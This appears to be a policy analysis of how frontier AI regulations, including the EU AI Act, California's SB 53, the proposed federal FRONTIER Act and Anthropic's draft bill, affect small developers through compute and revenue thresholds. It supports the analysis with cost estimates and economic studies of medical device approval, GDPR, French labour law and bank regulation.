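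The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The act has no revenue condition, so a company of ten people with a model trained on 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP starts with the same duties as Google. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and small firms can follow a simpler route under the code of practice, which the Commission has endorsed as a way to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A firm with €10 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to one and a half times its annual turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

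Firms that modify models have more protection. Under the guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then its duties cover only the modification. Suppose a firm adapts a 70-billion-parameter model whose training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would become a provider at 2.1 × 10^24. If it trains the model on a further billion tokens, it uses

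6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

which is one five-thousandth of that line. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore leaves a firm outside the provider's duties. It may still have duties under other parts of the act if it sells the result for a high-risk use such as hiring.

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold as technology changes, and it can place a model below the threshold in the stricter class if the model is capable enough. California's SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature, which receives annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology.

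### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, identifies as H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. They took it from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it:

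| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration |
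| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The government would license the verification organisations, but developers would not need a licence to train or release a model. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend any frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. Renewal would require a new finding.

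The federal bill is stricter than SB 53 for smaller developers in several ways. Its basic transparency report includes risk assessments, which California requires only from large developers. Even a developer in the lowest tier can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The revenue threshold for the middle tier is also low, at an average of less than $17 million a year, so whether a developer falls in that tier depends on its spending. A research laboratory with $20 million in yearly revenue and $500 million in yearly AI spending would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill, while California would require only the basic report from it.

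The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less clear than California's SB 53 about firms that adapt models. SB 53 looks at the computing power that the firm itself used. The House bill covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model with enough computing power, and it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. Suppose a start-up spends a few thousand dollars to fine-tune an open-weight model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The start-up could argue that it adapted the model rather than trained it. An attorney general could reply that fine-tuning is training and that the original run counts. The first reading seems closer to the bill's purpose, but with penalties of up to $1 million a day, small firms would want Congress to clarify the text.

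The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years, but could not lower them. If training gets cheaper and small firms begin to cross 10^26 with harmless models, the official could exempt them by raising the compute threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model below 10^26. This protects small developers from an agency extending the rules to them on its own, but leaves the gap that Newsom complained about.

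The bill would also stop states from imposing their own obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it is meant to displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the earlier discussion draft could displace three state frontier laws. A start-up above the compute threshold would then follow one set of rules, but it would face a federal daily penalty where it faces no fines under California's law.

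### The price of crossing a compute line

A compute threshold protects small developers only while few of them can afford to cross it. The rental cost of a training run is

cost = training compute ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly rent

Nvidia's B200 chip has a rated speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 per cent of that speed in training, an illustrative utilisation rate, it performs 3.24 × 10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations (FLOP) then takes about 3.1 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes about 31 million. At an illustrative rent of $4 per chip-hour, the first run costs about $12 million and the second about $123 million.

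These figures are proportional to the rent, so $8 an hour would double them. Training on 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, could nearly halve them. The figures exclude failed experiments, data and wages. Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several leading models, so the total cost is much higher than the rent.

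Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has estimated that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year. If rents follow, the price of crossing each line falls like this:

| Training compute | At the start | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $12 million | $5.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $123 million | $56 million | $33 million |

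Chip rents can also rise temporarily during shortages. But if this trend continues for five years, an ordinary venture-funded start-up would be able to afford a 10^25 FLOP training run, and a well-funded one would be able to afford a 10^26 FLOP run.

Better algorithms also make the thresholds less meaningful, because developers need less computing for the same result. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security estimated that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of training a model of any given capability by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly four each year. If chips contribute a factor of 1.3 each year, algorithms contribute about three, and after five years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Scharre expected that rising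 costs might leave only a few companies at the frontier while capabilities spread quickly to other developers.

So a fixed threshold can end up covering cheap models that nobody considers advanced and missing new models as capable as those that prompted the law.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many AI models would exceed fixed training-compute thresholds by the end of 2028. With 90 per cent confidence, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, which is too early to test the forecast but shows how much growth it assumes. The thresholds would capture fewer developers than models, since one company can release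 several models a year.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028. Such a threshold would spare most small developers, but it would also release a dangerous model from regulation once someone trained another with more than ten times as much compute.

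### Anthropic's draft and the Sacks objection

The sharpest dispute about small developers concerns a draft bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has favoured frontier legislation for some time. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company backed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer federal rules. A month later David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of driving state rules that hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

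Anthropic's draft AI safety bill reached the press in October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and release reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, at the department's request.

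In a 17 October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

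Sacks has a point about compute, since a training run that costs about $12 million in rented computing and is a hundredth of the frontier's scale no longer marks a frontier company. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) covers only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and also have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The revenue threshold rises with inflation.

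Four invented developers show how much difference the money condition makes. Each offers its model in both the United States and Europe.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | EU stricter class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, $10 million revenue, $30 million AI spending | None | None | None | Yes |
| Software company: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million AI revenue, $200 million AI spending | None | None | Covered | Yes |
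| Funded start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $40 million revenue, $300 million AI spending | Basic duties | Basic duties | None | Yes |
| Research laboratory: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $500 million AI spending | Basic duties | Large tier | None | Yes |

The start-up in the first row looks like the firm that Sacks wants to protect, and Anthropic's framework doesn't cover it. The framework is also less strict than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act for the developers in the last two rows, which have big models but modest revenue. Its lower compute threshold adds only companies like the one in the second row, which have a lot of money and a model behind the frontier. These companies aren't small, though some are young. The framework would also cover many AI start-ups if they passed $500 million in revenue and trained their own models. Sacks may have meant this by "eventually", but those start-ups still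 wouldn't make up most of Silicon Valley.

The conclusion holds for the bill only if the bill's scope matches the framework's. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a translation of those ideas into legislative language. But Baker Botts takes the revenue and spending figures from the framework, not the draft, and the news reports don't quote the draft's scope clause. If that clause left out the revenue and spending condition, Sacks would be right. The passage of his post in 24/7 Wall St. doesn't mention the condition.

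The framework doesn't say how to count computing when a company fine-tunes someone else's model, so a software company with $600 million in AI revenue can't be sure whether adapting a large open-weight model would bring it under the rules. The framework recommends that a government agency review the criteria every year, which could answer such questions. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found rulemaking "almost nonexistent" in the draft bill, in comments quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Without a working way to raise the 10^25 threshold, the draft would rely entirely on its financial condition to limit which developers it covers as training got cheaper.

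Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposes heavy regulation, argued in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that lawmakers who want to spare start-ups should base their thresholds on revenue. Anthropic's framework also covers developers that spend $1 billion a year on research, whatever their revenue, but a start-up with that budget can afford a compliance team.

Sacks has a broader objection that thresholds don't resolve. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop asking for evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes the post and agrees that the push for regulation looks like capture. A voluntary slowdown by the leaders would put no paperwork on smaller firms, but it would do nothing about a careless competitor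 just behind them.

Most critics of the draft thought it was too weak. After the leak, Cimino listed the main criticisms as the override of state laws, the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model, the high bar for catastrophic risk and the failure to respond to the summer's security incidents. He didn't list the burden on start-ups. Bullock considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important respects.

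### The bills in December 2026

None of these federal proposals had become law by the start of December. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their bill. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Whether it exempts small developers will depend on its thresholds, which the article doesn't give.

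The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and sponsors must reintroduce it. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senate Democrats are preparing an AI agenda for January and that Cruz hopes to find common ground with them on catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump still prefers self-policing, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that could hinder the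 industry.

Some newer proposals would burden small developers more than the current bills do. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports audits for all frontier developers, AP reports, while Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require them only from large ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that developers be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. A start-up would have to keep paying its staff during the wait, though they could spend some of that time on other work. A size threshold could also exempt it.

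### Evidence on compliance costs

There are very few official estimates of what frontier AI laws cost developers. The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models, so the assessment does not cover the cost of those rules. California's fiscal analyses of bills estimate costs to the state, not to the regulated companies.

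Most of the compliance cost estimates in circulation are for the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies estimated that a firm would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act, used the study to argue that a small firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS objected that this exaggerated its findings. It pointed out that many firms already have a quality management system, and that its estimate that compliance could add up to 17 per cent to a system's cost applied only to firms that met none of the requirements beforehand. Both organisations were projecting costs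 before the law took effect, so neither measured what firms actually paid.

Surveys of start-ups have a similar weakness. In 2022, the appliedAI initiative in Munich and several European AI associations surveyed 113 start-ups about the EU's AI Act. About a third expected the act to classify their systems as high-risk, well above the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent, and 16 per cent were considering whether to stop developing AI or leave the EU. The founders were describing their fears about a draft, and those who feared it most had more reason to answer. The survey also predates the point at which the rules on general-purpose models took shape.

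There is indirect evidence that compliance is cheap for the largest developers. Transformer infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 that they don't expect it to be onerous. The inference is reasonable, although a company might also support an expensive law to prevent a worse one or to burden its rivals. The two companies' support is weak evidence about costs for small developers, because SB 315's audits don't apply to them.

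There is also no record of what the audits cost, since Illinois doesn't require them until 2028. The price will depend on how strict they are. Bullock criticised Anthropic's draft for not having the government license auditors, arguing that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license the verification organisations, which should raise their quality and their fees. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report on their market every year.

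Without direct figures, comparing compliance costs with the cost of a training run gives some sense of scale. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs a developer $1 million for each model, enough to pay for a few specialists and an outside evaluation. The computing costs are the ones calculated above.

| Training compute | Compliance as a share of computing cost now | After five years of cheaper computing |
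|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 8% | 30% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.8% | 3% |

For a developer that crosses California's threshold, $1 million is a small addition to what it has already spent, and SB 53's basic report should cost much less than that. The EU's threshold is more worrying for small firms. If this trend continues, a start-up could soon train a 10^25 FLOP model for a few million dollars, and compliance would add almost a third to that cost unless the Commission raised the threshold or the simpler route for small firms worked well.

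Small companies have shown some willingness to accept the European rules. The list of code of practice signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Pleias, a small French developer of open models, and the image-model company Bria AI, alongside Google and OpenAI. But the code's safety and security chapter covers only models in the stricter class, and Pleias trains its models with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Its signature suggests that it can accept the copyright and transparency chapters, but provides no evidence about the cost of the heavier duties.

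There appears to be no causal study of what a frontier law costs developers. Such a study would compare developers just above a threshold with similar ones just below it, or track the same firms before and after a law took effect. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet. So few companies are near the thresholds that one merger or failed product could also affect the results more than the law does.

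Costs that reach customers through contracts are even harder to observe, because the contracts are usually confidential. The law firm Baker Botts advises companies that build on or buy advanced AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers now, because it expects these subjects to shape future contracts. A small firm that adapts a large developer's model might then have to keep records or report incidents to its supplier within days, even though no frontier law applies to it. However, Baker Botts sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in predicting that clients will need it.

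## What do older licensing and threshold rules show about smaller firms?

Economists have measured how several older regulations affected firms of different sizes. In the United States, riskier medical devices need an approval that works much like a licence. The European Union's data protection law covers firms of almost any size. French labour law and American banking law add duties once a firm passes a size threshold, as California's SB 53 does.

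The studies agree fairly well that approval requirements discourage small and inexperienced firms, and that size thresholds spare the smallest firms but discourage some others from growing. There is much less evidence on whether costs reach firms that a law exempts, which is the main worry about frontier AI laws.

### The wait for approval

A company can't sell a high-risk medical device, such as a coronary stent, in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to bring a new kind of device through approval with companies that followed with similar devices. The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer for approval, which implies a wait of about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower.

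OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), which covers an earlier version of the study with data from 1977 to 2007, reports that Stern blamed longer reviews of new devices on unfamiliar procedures rather than unfamiliar technology. Reviews became shorter once the FDA published guidelines for a type of device. Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014), an early version of the study, put the reduction at about 40 per cent.

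Stern estimates that the extra delay adds $6.7 million, or about 7 per cent, to the average $94 million cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. A large company can absorb that, but a small one may have to raise more money before it has anything to sell.

Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers. In the 2014 version, financially constrained firms were underrepresented among pioneers by 25 to 52 per cent. This is consistent with small firms avoiding the longer wait, but they may also avoid pioneering when the research is expensive. Every company in the comparison needed approval, so the figures reflect the burden of going first, not the burden of needing approval.

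### What happened when approval became easier

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared heavier and lighter regulation of medical devices. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. Makers of Class III devices generally have to provide clinical evidence, and spend an average of $75 million to complete the process. Makers of Class II devices typically have to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They spend an average of $24 million and are delayed by an average of ten months. Makers of Class I devices usually only have to register. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, which had some reason to make regulation look expensive.

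Rogers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in two groups:

effect = (change in reclassified devices) − (change in comparison devices)

Suppose patents for a reclassified device rise from 8 a year to 20, while patents for similar devices that stayed in their class rise from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is 12 − 2 = 10 patents a year. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without reclassification. Rogers tried three comparison groups: devices with similar histories, devices for similar medical problems, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. In the decade before reclassification, the reclassified devices showed no sign of a different trend from the matched group.

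| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Rose by 140% or more | Rose by about 62%, though not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Rose by 600%, counted by applications to the FDA | Rose by 72%, counted by patents |
| Prices of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Fell by 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No clear change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% |

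The 600 per cent increase in new firms started from a very low base. Each type of device attracted about 0.1 new firms a year before the change (one a decade) and about 0.7 afterwards (one every 17 months), which is still a large increase for a specialised product.

Inexperienced firms gained the most. Rogers ranked companies by how much time they had spent waiting for FDA approvals. New device applications rose by roughly 850 per cent among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50 per cent among the most experienced. Patenting also rose most among the smallest third of companies by assets, but the asset figures cover only publicly listed companies and so leave out private start-ups.

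The wave of entrants doesn't seem to have come mainly from large companies setting up subsidiaries. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after the FDA moved those devices to a lower class in 2008, and only one was a subsidiary.

The main weakness is that the comparison of Class III with Class II rests on 12 reclassifications. The FDA also chose established devices that it considered relatively low-risk for their class, so the results might not hold for a new or unusually dangerous product. The estimated fall in prices depends on how researchers match devices to medical procedures. It was about 13 per cent when Rogers used matches made by human coders instead of a language model.

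### Safety without prior approval

Moving devices from Class II to the less regulated Class I appears to have made them safer. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. A company that had met the FDA's Class II requirements could often use that fact to defend itself in court. It lost that defence when its device moved to Class I, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, their makers had no such defence to lose, and Rogers found no improvement in safety.

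Larger companies improved safety more than small ones did. A small company can go bankrupt instead of paying a large damages award, so the threat of a lawsuit has less effect on it. Rogers suggests that governments could require small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to monitor them. An exempt AI developer might also cause more harm than it could pay for. Mandatory insurance would be a remedy there too, though it would raise the minimum cost of compliance.

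The age of a product mattered too. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stopped making its safety record worse once that type of device had existed for about 30 years, and that moving one from Class II to Class I did so after about 63 years. Frontier models are far younger than either cut-off. The cut-offs are imprecise, but it makes sense that a regulator can relax its review of a product once it knows well how that product fails.

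Other researchers are more cautious about safety. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, written about an earlier version of the study, described the results on harm after moves from Class III to Class II as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) modelled the trade-off between earlier access to devices and better information about their quality. They could not distinguish American policy from the policy with the greatest total benefit, and concluded that the European Union could gain from more testing. Rogers notes that their work concerned high-risk heart devices. The two findings are therefore compatible, because testing before sale may be worthwhile for new, high-risk products even if it mostly keeps competitors out of older ones.

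### A broad rule with almost no size exemption

The early effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give some idea of what happens when a costly rule covers small firms too. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, limits how firms collect, share and use personal data, and it applies to firms anywhere that serve EU residents. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The GDPR has no equivalent of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees can skip some record-keeping, but only in narrow circumstances.

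In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned more than 27,000 websites from an internet address in France, starting in the two days before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and ending that December. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down about 15 per cent from 14.5.

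Websites mostly kept the big suppliers. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The shares are percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among 100 firms scores 100. The index rose 17 per cent for all suppliers together, from 146 to 171, and 25 per cent in advertising. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration, which fell slightly among the remaining suppliers.

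The websites were customers trying to reduce their own legal risk, and nobody had ordered them to prefer large suppliers. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site that earns little in Europe could still face a large penalty there, so it has a strong incentive to do more than the law requires.

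By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration were back to about where they had started, though advertising was still 6 per cent more concentrated. The harm to small suppliers may have been mostly temporary, or websites may have gone back to their old practices once they saw nobody enforcing the rule. European regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry for such practices until late 2020. The number of suppliers per site had also been growing for years, which makes the recovery harder to interpret.

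The researchers had no clean comparison group, because the GDPR affected websites around the world. They also had only one set of scans from before the deadline. The fall in the first week is still convincing, since most of it happened within days and almost every type of supplier lost business. The data don't include prices, so they can't show whether websites ended up paying Google more.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues found larger and longer-lasting effects on smartphone apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps disappearing each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps left the store in the surrounding months. In the following quarters, developers launched 47 per cent fewer new apps than before.

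The apps that left accounted for only about 3 per cent of total usage. The loss of new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 per cent, nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed. If they could, the rule would mainly have stopped the failures, and people would hardly have noticed. Using a model of how users choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the regulation would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

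The same researchers also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who were still active after the change, so it may understate the damage.

The weakest part of the study is the link between app exits and the GDPR. In the year after the rule took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers left the store. Average exit rates in six distant countries, including India, Japan and Russia, ranged from 38 to 50 per cent. Developers everywhere may have reacted to the GDPR, or something else may have driven out apps everywhere. Google, for example, had removed hundreds of thousands of apps in 2017 for breaking its policies.

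Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's crackdowns came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter, and that new launches fell by about half on Apple's store too. The GDPR probably caused a good part of the change, but the study doesn't establish exactly how much. Because it counts apps rather than companies, it also doesn't show directly whether small developers did worse than large ones.

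### Compliance work by size of firm

In American data, the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their money on regulatory compliance, though they would if compliance costs were mostly fixed. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of their wage bill firms spend on complying with government rules. According to NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, the researchers scored 19,636 job tasks from a US Labor Department database by how closely each related to regulation, then combined the scores with data on occupations and wages at individual workplaces.

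Trebbi and Zhang found that firms spent on average between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent of their wage bill on compliance from 2002 to 2014, depending on how broadly they defined compliance. In the published version of their paper, they report that the share is highest at firms with around 500 employees and falls again among larger firms. At its peak, the share is about 47 per cent greater than at the smallest firms, so if the smallest firms spent 2 per cent, firms with 500 employees would spend about 2.9 per cent.

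The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible reasons for the pattern. The first is fixed costs, which would explain why the share falls between medium-sized and very large firms. The other two are that many rules set lighter duties for small firms and that officials enforce rules unevenly, either of which could explain why the smallest firms spend less than medium-sized ones. A firm with 500 employees has often outgrown the lighter duties but is still too small to spread the fixed costs.

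The Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* acknowledges that its measure leaves out money firms pay to outside lawyers and consultants. Industry surveys put outside advisers at only 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but those are averages, and a very small firm is more likely to hire a lawyer by the hour than to employ one. The measure also doesn't count months spent waiting for permission, or firms that never opened because of regulation. The study is therefore good evidence that medium-sized firms have the heaviest compliance burden in wages, but weaker evidence that small firms' total burden is light.

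### Firms just below a threshold

A size threshold also gives firms a reason to stay small. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees has had to set up formal bodies to represent its workers, share profits with them and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. Suppose these duties cost €40,000 a year and each extra worker brings in €5,000 in profit. A firm that grows from 49 workers to 50 then earns €35,000 less a year, and it has to reach 57 workers to return to its earlier profit.

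Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, using official records on French firms and their patents. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share that patented dropped sharply just below 50 employees. The researchers also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets, which a single firm can't control. Firms just below the threshold increased their patenting less than firms of other sizes, presumably because they didn't want to grow.

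"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" estimates that the duties French labour law imposes on firms with 50 or more employees worked like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 per cent. The reduction was limited to minor improvements. The drop in innovation among firms just below 50 employees is visible in the data, but the figure for the whole economy depends on a model of how innovation spreads and how firms grow. Some firms may also have under-reported their employee numbers, which would make the distortion look larger than it was.

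Alvero, Ando and Xiao applied similar reasoning to American banks in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and much heavier ones above $50 billion. If more banks than expected have assets just below a threshold, some are probably limiting their growth to stay below it. A bank that gives up $500 million in loans that would have earned 1 per cent a year must expect the rules to cost it at least $5 million a year.

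The researchers concluded from the number of banks just below each threshold that the rules were costly, but much less so than banks claimed when asked. The surveys of AI start-ups may overstate costs in the same way, because they asked founders to predict the effects of a law they feared. The number of banks below a threshold may not reflect compliance costs alone, though. At $10 billion, a bank also becomes subject to a cap on the fees it can charge when customers use debit cards, and some banks may have stayed small to keep that income.

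A legislature can also raise a threshold that has begun to cover firms it didn't intend to cover. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve kept the power to apply some of those rules to banks above $100 billion.

### Large-bank standards at small banks

Small banks have long complained that examiners hold them to standards written for large ones. Bankers call this "trickle-down" regulation. One of their main examples was stress testing, in which a bank estimates whether it would survive a severe recession. In May 2012, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators responded with a joint statement saying they did not require or expect banks with $10 billion or less in assets to run the kinds of stress tests that larger banks had to run.

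The statement suggests that many bankers believed otherwise, since regulators rarely clarify a point that nobody disputes. It doesn't show whether examiners had asked small banks for such tests. The claim that they had is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly testimony. Bankers have an interest in exaggerating the problem, and senior regulators can describe official policy but may not know what every examiner says in a meeting. Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check either account.

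### Which lessons apply to frontier AI

The older rules differ from the AI regimes in how many firms they affect, whether they exempt small firms, and whether anyone has to wait for approval.

| Rule | Fixed costs | Size exemption | Wait for approval | Firms affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device review | High | None from the review itself | Yes, often many months | Many device makers |
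| GDPR | Yes | Very narrow | No | Most firms that handle EU residents' data |
| US regulation as a whole | Varies by rule | Common | For some rules | All employers |
| French labour law | Partly; some costs grow with the workforce | Below 50 employees | No | Many near the line |
| Dodd-Frank rules for larger banks | Yes | Below $10 billion or $50 billion in assets | No | Few near the line |
| US state frontier AI laws | Yes | No duties below 10^26 operations; lighter duties below $500 million in revenue | No | Very few |
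| EU AI Act, stricter class | Yes | Presumption starts above 10^25 FLOP | No | Few now, probably more later |
| US chip export licences | Yes | None based on the buyer's revenue | Yes | Chip buyers in about 45 countries |

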